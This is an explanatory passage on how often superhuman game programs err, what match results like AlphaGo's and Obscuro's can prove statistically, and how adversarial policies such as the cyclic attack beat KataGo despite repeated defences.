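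The researchers also measured the agents' progress by their moves, not their explanations. For Four in a Row, they used the same solver as Kong and colleagues. All 12 human players chose the solver's best move more often as they gained experience, but the agents' improvements were noisy and often didn't last.

In CircleCat, one agent's notes already included the advice to close exits shared by several escape routes. The agent still waited until the cat was next to the edge before blocking an exit there, and the cat escaped. The agent then added more advice to its notes, but the cat escaped in much the same way in the next game.

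## How often do superhuman players err, and what can a match result prove?

Nobody can count exactly how many blunders a strong Go program makes, so the best measurements come from smaller games that a solver can check, such as Connect Four and Chomp, which Kong and colleagues studied.

### Error rates in games with exact solutions

The researchers compared a standard AlphaZero-style program with two variants. In one, tested only on Chomp, the network received the three most recent positions instead of the current one alone. In the other, the training also favoured moves that the solver recommended. Each Chomp program trained on 7,000 games of self-play and each Connect Four program on 14,000. They trained every program three times from different random starting points, then recorded 60 self-play games for each program and board. They also tested the programs on a few dozen positions reached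 by random legal moves.

| Game | Program | Moves that matched the solver | Games without a mismatch | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | Solver-trained | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Three positions | 48.3% | 0 of 60 | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Solver-trained | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
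| Chomp, 10×11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Three positions | 46.3% | 0 of 60 | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Solver-trained | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The Chomp percentages cover only positions that the player to move could win, so every mismatch is a blunder. The standard program gave away the win in 39% of these positions on the 9×10 board and in 53% on the 10×11 board.

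In Connect Four, a move that differs from the solver's choice is not always a blunder. In a 39-move game that the paper prints in full, the standard program played both sides and departed from the solver's choices eight times. Five of these moves were blunders, and the other three only hastened a loss or delayed a win.

These figures show how far from perfect play a program trained by self-play can be, but not how often a superhuman program blunders. Kong and colleagues call their programs strong but report no games against people. A superhuman program only has to make fewer or less serious errors than its opponents, as TD-Gammon did when moving its checkers.

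### Where the errors fall

Most of the errors in the printed games come early. In the Connect Four game, all eight mismatches occur in the first 22 moves. On the rectangular Chomp boards, the standard program blunders on moves 1, 2 and 9 of one game and on the first three moves of the other, and makes no errors after that. One would expect this from a program that relies on search, because the search can reach the end of the game as the board empties.

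Board shape also matters a great deal. The standard program made no errors in the printed games on square Chomp boards of 9×9 and 10×10, where the first player has a simple way to win. The player first takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. Whenever the opponent shortens one, the player shortens the other by the same amount.

Adding one column to the 10×10 board breaks this symmetry, and the program then got its first move wrong every time. A tester who used only square boards could have concluded that it played Chomp perfectly.

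### What the solver's advice changed

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. The solver-trained variant used this one:

loss = policy loss + value loss + λ × solver loss

The policy loss measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's visit counts, and the value loss measures how far its value estimate is from the final result. The solver loss grows when the network gives a low probability to the solver's best moves, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The program did not use the solver during play.

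In Connect Four, the share of moves that didn't match the solver's choices fell from 21.5% to 15.1%, and the first mismatch came around move 6 on average instead of move 2. The program still had at least one mismatch in every game. In its own printed game, it departed from the solver's choices three times in 42 moves, and all three were blunders.

The effect was much larger in Chomp, where the solver's advice is simpler because a move either keeps the win or loses it. Giving the network three positions didn't help. This suggests the standard program lacked a good enough training signal, although the researchers say they haven't isolated the cause.

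Connect Four games provide some evidence that self-play can teach a program the wrong lesson. When the standard program played a copy of itself, the player to move was in a lost position 814 times and went on to win from 117 of them (14%) because the opponent later made an error. When such recoveries within a game happen in training, the value network learns that a lost position is good. This can't fully explain the program's errors, because the solver-trained program made fewer errors yet won from a larger share of its lost positions (150 of 863, or 17%).

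Developers can't apply the same remedy to Go or to full-board chess, because no solver exists to supply the advice.

### How small error rates add up

A program can choose well on nearly every move and still lose fairly often. Suppose it has a chance p of making a decisive error on each move, meaning one that costs it the game. If the moves are independent, its chance of making at least one such error in n moves is:

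1 − (1 − p)^n

KataGo made 145 moves in its second game against Shin Jin-seo, so 150 is a reasonable figure for a long game of Go.

| Chance of a decisive error per move | At least one in 150 moves | At least one in 750 moves (five long games) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 53% |
| 1% | 78% | More than 99.9% |

The formula can also convert a failure rate per game into an error rate per move. A program that makes a decisive error in one of every five long games makes one on only about 0.15% of its moves, or one move in 670. To reduce its failures to one game in 100, its developers would have to cut that rate to about one move in 15,000.

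The rate of decisive errors can be much lower than the rate of blunders because opponents don't punish every blunder. If a program blunders on 1% of its moves but its opponents punish only one blunder in ten, about 0.1% of its moves are decisive errors. The same program would lose far more often to an opponent who punished every blunder.

### Why errors are not independent

The solver-trained program's blunders on the 9×10 Chomp board were clustered in a minority of games. It blundered in 58 of 1,123 winning positions (5.2%), and each game had about 19 such positions. If the blunders had been independent, about 37% of the games would have had none. Instead, 57% had none, and the other 26 games averaged more than two each. The first blunder in those games usually came within a move of move 13, so the program probably had trouble with one stage of the game. Differences between its three trained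 copies may account for some of the clustering.

When a program's errors cluster in certain kinds of position, its record depends on how often its opponents reach those positions. For example, two hypothetical programs each play 150 moves a game. The first has a 0.1% chance of making a bad move on every turn. The second makes bad moves only in one kind of position, which arises in 3% of its games, and it makes five bad moves in each of those games. Both average 0.15 bad moves a game, but the first makes at least one in 14% of its games and the second in only 3%.

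The second program looks safer until an opponent learns to reach the kind of position it misplays. If the opponent can do this in half the games, the same program, unchanged, will make mistakes in half the games.

Results from the 10×11 Chomp board are similar. The solver-trained program found a winning move in all 793 winning positions from its own games, but in only 29 of the 35 random winning positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that it had become brittle in positions that perfect play may never reach. An opponent might not be able to exploit all the errors, because some of these positions could not arise against a program that plays correctly from the start.

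### From a score to a rating

In most matches there is no solver to check the moves, so the score is the main evidence of strength. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, converts scores into rating differences. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The rating difference D for an expected score E is 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)). The Fog of War chess program Obscuro scored 80% against the top-ranked human, which gives 400 × log₁₀(4), or about 241 points.

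That figure is very imprecise because the match had only 20 games. The 95% confidence interval for Obscuro's true expected score runs from about 56% to 94%, which corresponds to a lead of 44 to 486 points.

Ratings also depend on a factor called K, and a higher K gives recent games more weight. After each game, the rating system changes a player's rating by K × (result − expected score), where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. With K at 20, a player with an expected score of 80% gains 4 points for a win and loses 16 for a loss.

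Straka and colleagues recalculated the ratings on the Generals.io ladder with several values of K, a setting that the analyst chooses. Their agent led the next player by about 155 points whether K was 10 or 40. They then repeated the calculation many times with randomly chosen days of play. Another player equalled or overtook the agent in 0.3% of these trials with K at 10, but in 25% with K at 40, so the certainty of the agent's lead depended heavily on K.

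### Could an equal player have done as well?

An exact binomial test asks how often an evenly matched player would get a given score by luck. The chance of exactly k wins in n independent games, each with a chance q of winning, is:

C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k games are the wins. For Obscuro's 16 wins in 20, q is 0.5, and the chances of 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 wins add up to 6,196/1,048,576, or about 0.6%. Zhang and Sandholm report twice this figure, 1.18%, because their test also counts results equally lopsided in the human's favour.

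The same calculation shows how little a short match proves by itself:

| Match | Score for the winner | Chance that an evenly matched player would do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 | 19% |
| AlphaGo against Ke Jie, 2017 | 3–0 | 13% |
| Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, 2026, with two stones | 2–1 | 50% |
| Obscuro against the top-ranked player, 2024 | 16–4 | 0.6% |

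AlphaGo's win over Lee would not pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It's still reasonable to believe that AlphaGo was stronger, but much of the evidence comes from outside the match, including the results of its later versions. Shin's win provides almost no evidence about whether he would beat KataGo more often than not with two stones, and his remarks afterwards were similarly cautious.

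Whether a result is statistically significant can depend on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. Straka and colleagues report a p-value of 3.2% for their agent's 32–18 record against the player shimatetsu, using a one-sided test that counts only results in the agent's favour. A two-sided test, which counts results in both directions and which Zhang and Sandholm used, gives about 6.5%. The agent's 189–67 record against Mithraaaa is highly significant under either test.

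A short match is also weak evidence of how often a program fails. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true loss rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. That range includes David Silver's estimate of one in five.

### What 60 wins in a row can prove

The longest unbeaten run by a version of AlphaGo against professionals came between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, when an account called Magister, later renamed Master, won 60 games on the Go servers Tygem and FoxGo. The account beat Ke Jie three times and Shin Jin-seo in game 57, among others. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017) quotes Hassabis's announcement that the player was a new prototype of AlphaGo.

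An evenly matched player would win 60 games in a row about once in 10^18 attempts, so luck can't explain the record. But it's much less informative about how rare Master's failures were. If its true chance of losing a game was q, its chance of winning all 60 was (1 − q)^60. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest loss rate that the record doesn't exclude at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

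Dividing 3 by the number of games gives a rough 95% upper limit on Master's loss rate, which is 5% for 60 straight wins. The exact limit is 4.9%, and at that rate Master would still have lost at least one game in about 22% of five-game matches. If its true loss rate was 1%, it had a 55% chance of winning all 60 games, so the record can't distinguish a program that loses one game in 100 from one that never loses. Master would have needed 299 wins in a row to show with the same confidence that its loss rate was below 1%.

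The Chomp study contains a small example of the same problem. On the 9×10 board, the solver-trained program chose correctly in all 34 random positions that the researchers could score, but it blundered in 5.2% of the winning positions in its own games. A program with a 5.2% error rate in the random positions would still get all 34 right about 16% of the time.

### Conditions that favoured the program

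The 4.9% limit applies only to games like the ones Master played, which Hassabis described as "unofficial online games at fast time controls". Most of the professionals had overtime periods of 20 or 30 seconds and at most one minute of additional time. In 2026, Shin had five hours for each game against KataGo. A player with 20 seconds to think has little chance of finding a deep move like the one Lee played against AlphaGo in game four, and is more likely to make mistakes.

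Master also played about ten games a day under an unfamiliar name, so most opponents had no time to prepare. Some professionals played it several times (Park Junghwan lost to it five times), but all within a few days. The 60 games are therefore good evidence of how Master did in fast games against unprepared professionals, but weaker evidence of how it would have done against one who had studied it for months.

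Not all such conditions distort the result. Obscuro played the top-ranked human with three minutes per player and two extra seconds for each move. That is fast for chess, but Zhang and Sandholm explain that people don't usually play slow games of Fog of War chess, so the human knew this form of the game best.

A win rate also depends on how strong the opponents are. The Generals.io agent won 88% of its games against humans rated below 80 but 70% against those rated 100 or more. Its overall win rate would have been several points higher or lower against a different mix of opponents, even if it had played the same way.

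### Which games count?

Developers can also make a program look better by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a team privately tests ten versions of a program in three-game matches, and each version is exactly as strong as its human opponent. The chance that at least one version wins 3–0 is 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74%. If the team publishes only that match, the program will look stronger than its opponent.

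The best protection against selective reporting is to fix the program and the period in advance and count every game. Straka and colleagues came fairly close with their agent's two-month record, but they acknowledge choosing the period and some of the analysis afterwards. Master played on public servers, so DeepMind could not easily have hidden a defeat.

Researchers sometimes have a good reason to leave a game out. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 of Obscuro's 117 games against players of varied skill, for reasons such as lost connections, opponents who left early and opponents clearly losing on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100. If it had lost all 17 excluded games, its score would have been 83% instead of 97%, so the exclusions could have inflated the score but could not have changed the overall result. OpenAI Five's researchers instead counted abandoned games as wins.

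Connection failures raise the same question. Scientific American mentions reports that one of Master's games ended in a tie because the professional Chen Yaoye lost his network connection. Leaving out that game would raise the upper limit on Master's loss rate only from 4.9% to 5.0%. The connection failure in the Generals.io agent's 22–1 series against zero v3 matters more, because leaving out that game would make the record 22–0.

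People who operate the programs make mistakes too. Aja Huang, who entered Master's moves, and Fan Hui later disclosed that in two of the 60 games the operator had accidentally played a different move from the one AlphaGo chose. Master won both games anyway, but a loss in either would have provided little evidence about AlphaGo's judgement.

It makes sense to leave out losses caused by a cable problem or a mistyped move when estimating how well a program chooses moves. But someone who relies on the whole system to win should count such technical losses, as Chinook's team did when they resigned the game in which their program froze.

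## Can an opponent make a superhuman player fail on purpose?

In Go, an opponent can deliberately make a superhuman program fail. Researchers have trained programs that beat KataGo in most games, even though a novice can beat those programs. They follow adversarial policies, which are ways of playing learned by training only to beat one particular program, not to play well in general. A human player has also copied the method and won without a computer's help. The main experiments, from 2022 to 2024, included tests of three defences, and new attacks got past all of them.

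### Training against a fixed opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, started with a fixed copy of KataGo, which they call the victim. They could give its network any position and read the output, but they did not use the network's weights. They then trained an adversary much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, with these changes:

1. The adversary played against the victim instead of itself. It learned only from its own turns, so it did not learn to imitate the victim.
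2. Whenever the adversary's search reached the opponent's turn, it took the reply from the victim's policy network. An ordinary program uses its own network there.
3. The victim became stronger in stages. The adversary began with random weights and could not have learned much from losing every game to the best version. The researchers therefore started with an early version of KataGo without search, moved on to later versions as the adversary improved, and then gave the latest version more and more visits.

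The second change lets the adversary set traps. Suppose a move wins unless the opponent finds one particular reply, and the victim's policy network gives that reply a probability of 2%. An ordinary search concentrates on the correct reply and rejects the move. The adversary's search gives the victim a 98% chance of missing the reply, so it rates the move highly.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, much like the adversary in *Approximate exploitability*. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo's average prediction was a win by about 134 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

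This result depended on a scoring rule for computer Go, and a small amount of search stopped the attack. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version. A new adversary trained against this version found a much more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. In the cyclic attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. This looks good for KataGo because the inside group seems dead, but if the adversary surrounds the ring, KataGo has to capture the inside group or break out before the ring runs out of liberties.

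Wang and colleagues describe one game move by move. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move:

| Move | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 10 | The adversary's poor opening gave KataGo an estimated chance of winning above 90% |
| 20 | The adversary began to build a small group that would normally be dead |
| 74 | It began to surround the KataGo stones around that group, which took more than 100 moves |
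| 189 | KataGo lost its last chance to save the ring, and with it the game |

According to Wang and colleagues, someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a move that saved the ring.

KataGo's designer, David Wu, suggested that the network estimates a group's safety by a local method that fails for larger groups. For example, it might add up liberties by passing a count from stone to stone, which could count some of them twice in a closed ring, but the researchers did not identify the calculation that goes wrong. They compared the network's activations for a closed ring and for an almost identical position with the ring broken, and found clear differences in a few parts of the 26th layer. Later training against the attack changed the same parts, so they are probably involved in the error.

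### Why does more search help so little?

KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. By then, KataGo has usually been unable to save the ring for several moves. In 25 defeats with ten million visits a move, its last chance to save the ring came an average of 8.4 moves before the earliest possible capture.

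Eight moves is not very deep for a search of that size. The more likely problem is that the network's evaluations do little to direct the search toward the ring. If the network rates KataGo's chances at 99% after almost any move, a move that saves the ring scores no better than one on the other side of the board, and the search may spend most of its visits elsewhere.

More search helps in some positions. The researchers gave KataGo 500,000 visits in ten positions where it had chosen a losing move with 1,600, and it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

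The adversary's results against the same version of KataGo show a similar pattern:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version is already superhuman with more than 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, which is too slow for an ordinary game. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so it is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%), but the attack clearly still worked. The adversary also lost some games through its own errors. In five of its nine losses to KataGo with a million visits, it had first reached a winning position.

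The adversary won despite being a weak Go player. It used only 600 visits a move, and a novice on the team beat it. When the researchers let the public play it online for a month, it ranked at about the level of a beginner.

### Winning without a computer's help

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo received two stones from KataGo in 2026.

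Pelrine also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits a move. In the KataGo game, he built the inside group by move 36. By move 95, he had set up the position so that KataGo's best move was to complete the ring, and by move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210, when the ring could no longer escape.

These games show that the attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could calculate. Other players have since used it against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. The computer adversary was much less successful against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. This may be because its search still simulated KataGo's replies. Pelrine could adjust to his opponent's actual moves.

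### Training on known positions

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network with only 32 visits a move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against that network with 4,096 visits a move.

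*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested two later networks. A retrained adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and in 27% when it used 65,536. The attack still used a ring, but one of a slightly different shape.

Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, and the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network. The researchers then trained another adversary that built a larger ring. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the longer version of the same paper, reports that this adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The additional training took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the KataGo network, although the researchers started from an earlier adversary that already used a cyclic attack.

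Pelrine could copy these newer attacks too. He needed more than 20 attempts to make the narrow attack work against KataGo's December 2023 network with 512 visits. The attack with the larger ring worked on his third attempt against the same network with 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

Another adversary found a way to beat the December 2023 network without a ring. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Board*, describe how it works:

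1. The adversary arranges its stones so that KataGo plays a move that lets it capture two of KataGo's stones for nothing.
2. The adversary captures them, and KataGo tries to take a stone back.
3. The superko rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position on the board.
4. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had been dead.

The gift would make no sense even without the superko rule, because KataGo gains nothing from the exchange. KataGo had also trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

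The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits a move, after training with 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It became much less effective once KataGo had more than about 1,000 visits. The attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to find what follows, and more search makes this less likely. Pelrine managed the attack when KataGo had one visit a move but failed when it had 256 or 512.

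This weakness was also easier to repair. After Wu added examples to KataGo's training, the gift adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Still, the attack showed that KataGo's blind spots were not limited to rings.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Adding positions by hand protects only against attacks that somebody has already found, so Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process. In each round, they trained a version of KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved version. KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

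After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier adversaries in nearly every game if it had enough visits. Tseng and colleagues report that the adversary, after being trained once more, beat the defended program 90% of the time. Its training took 26% as much computing power as the defended program's. The 90% figure presumably comes from games in which the defended program searched less, because the adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

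The 26% covers the original adversary and all nine rounds of attack. The last round alone used only about 4% as much computing power as the defended program, but it built on all the earlier ones. The researchers also trained a separate adversary that didn't build on the earlier ones, using 5% of the program's computing power. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence provided some protection.

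The defence also made the program weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the KataGo network it started from, which beat it in about two-thirds of their games.

These attacks all used rings, but the rings differed in shape and surroundings. A human would see them as variations on one idea, and a player who knows how to stop one can probably stop the others. The defended program had to learn each variation separately, which is strong evidence that it had not learned the general idea.

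### A different kind of network

KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points and passes it across the board layer by layer. If this design caused the weakness, a network that could relate distant points directly might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, which can compare all parts of the board in a single layer.

The new program learned entirely by self-play and reached the level of top professionals when it searched long enough. The original adversary, which had never trained against this kind of network, still won 2.5% of games when the new program used 512 visits. After more training, the adversary won 78% of games even when the new program used 65,536 visits. That additional training took a relatively large amount of computing power, almost three-quarters of what was used to train the new program.

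In a test on a small 11×11 board, the program's error depended on whether a ring of stones was closed. With 512 visits, the program gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning a position with a closed ring, although Black was winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, so the error was not simply due to the board's complexity. With 2,048 visits, the program also evaluated the closed-ring position correctly.

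The experiment makes convolutional networks an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program has little incentive to explore unusual positions when its opponent reasons the same way. They did not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

### Do newer programs and other games have the same weakness?

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but the researchers did not test them because their software would have needed changes first. Their results therefore can't show whether KataGo's 2026 networks still fail. Each earlier repair left room for another cyclic attack, so it would be risky to assume the larger networks are safe without training a new adversary against them.

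Tseng and colleagues also mention a 2024 study of a network that combined convolutional and transformer parts. The network was stronger than a convolutional network of similar size and handled a set of cyclic positions better, but it still evaluated some of them incorrectly.

Evidence from other games is more limited. Before the work on KataGo, Adam Gleave and others had found adversarial policies for simulated humanoid robots that competed against each other. Those robots played below human level, so they may have lost because they were generally weak. Straka and colleagues report no such attack on their superhuman Generals.io agent.

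*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested a different kind of attack on programs for small versions of poker and other simple games. The attacker could remove some of a program's legal actions, such as raising, at chosen moments. In one family of poker games, the advantage of carefully timed removals over random ones grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Longer training did not help the programs recover. An opponent in a normal match can't remove legal moves, and the programs were not superhuman, so this is only indirect evidence about the systems that beat top players.

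### Does more strength make a program safer?

Researchers disagree about whether improving a program's average-case strength also improves its worst-case strength. David Silver believes further self-play corrects a program's errors, as AlphaZero corrected those of the earlier AlphaGo. On this view, the remaining weaknesses are rare, and more varied training should remove them.

Some of the Go results support him. Nobody is known to have used the cyclic attack against KataGo between its release in 2019 and the work by Wang and colleagues, even though many players, including professionals, regularly used the program. Training on a small number of extra games was also enough to defeat each known attack. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the ease of stopping a fixed attack as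 the one positive sign.

Wang, Tseng and their colleagues argue that average-case strength does not by itself bring worst-case strength. The best evidence is that the vision transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it became stronger at ordinary Go through self-play. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports the same pattern in a convolutional network trained for comparison.

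The results so far support their position for programs trained mainly by self-play, but are much less clear for programs trained against a wide range of opponents, such as AlphaStar's league. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program safe. Nine rounds may have been too few, especially since each adversary started from the previous one and kept using rings.

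The computing required would depend on how quickly new attacks become harder to find. The extra training for the larger-ring attack took 293 days on one V100 graphics processor. At that rate, a hundred more attacks would take 29,300 processor-days, about 70% of the estimated computing used for the May 2024 network. A large laboratory might have that much computing available, but each new attack should require more if the defence is working.

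Tseng and colleagues propose measuring progress by how much computing power an attacker needs to train a program that wins a given share of games while using no more search than its target. For a win rate of 50%, this amount can't exceed the computing power used to train the target, because an attacker could repeat that training and win half the games. A defence improves worst-case strength if it brings the amount an attacker needs closer to that limit. Researchers can find attacks that need little computing power, but they can't prove that no other attack needs less.

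### Was the attacker's access unfair?

One objection is that the adversary could consult KataGo's network throughout its training and during play. A human challenger in a match, such as Lee Sedol against AlphaGo, has no such access. The adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that this access mattered a great deal.

But Pelrine did not need access to his opponents' networks when he played them. He had learned the idea from games against one program and could use it against others. Access was much more important for discovering the attack than for using it. Keeping a program private may therefore offer limited protection if a similar program is public. Tseng and colleagues suggest that developers could also keep updating a program while opponents are trying to learn its weaknesses, which would make a fixed attack less useful, but they did not test this defence.

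### Why don't top players win this way in official matches?

Another objection is that a weakness matters little if top players rarely exploit it in serious competition. The reports of Shin's two wins over KataGo in 2026, for example, do not describe a cyclic attack.

A professional might avoid such an attack for practical reasons. The attacker gives up much of the board to set the trap, so a failed attempt usually loses the game. The attack also takes practice, and newer networks resist the older versions. If it worked once in 20 attempts, roughly the rate suggested by Pelrine's first success with the narrow attack, a player who tried it in all three games of a match would have only a 14% chance of winning any of them that way (1 − 0.95^3).

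Official matches between top players and the best programs are also rare, and a player has to know about a weakness to exploit it. Years of normal use did not reveal KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack, so a clean match record is weak evidence that a program has no similar weakness.

The vision transformer did lose to a professional because of another gap in its training. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, played the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening, and the program misplayed it and never caught up. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developers fixed by adding positions from the sequence to the training games. The researchers left those positions out when they trained the vision transformer. They asked Li not to play the Flying Dagger in a second game, and the program won.
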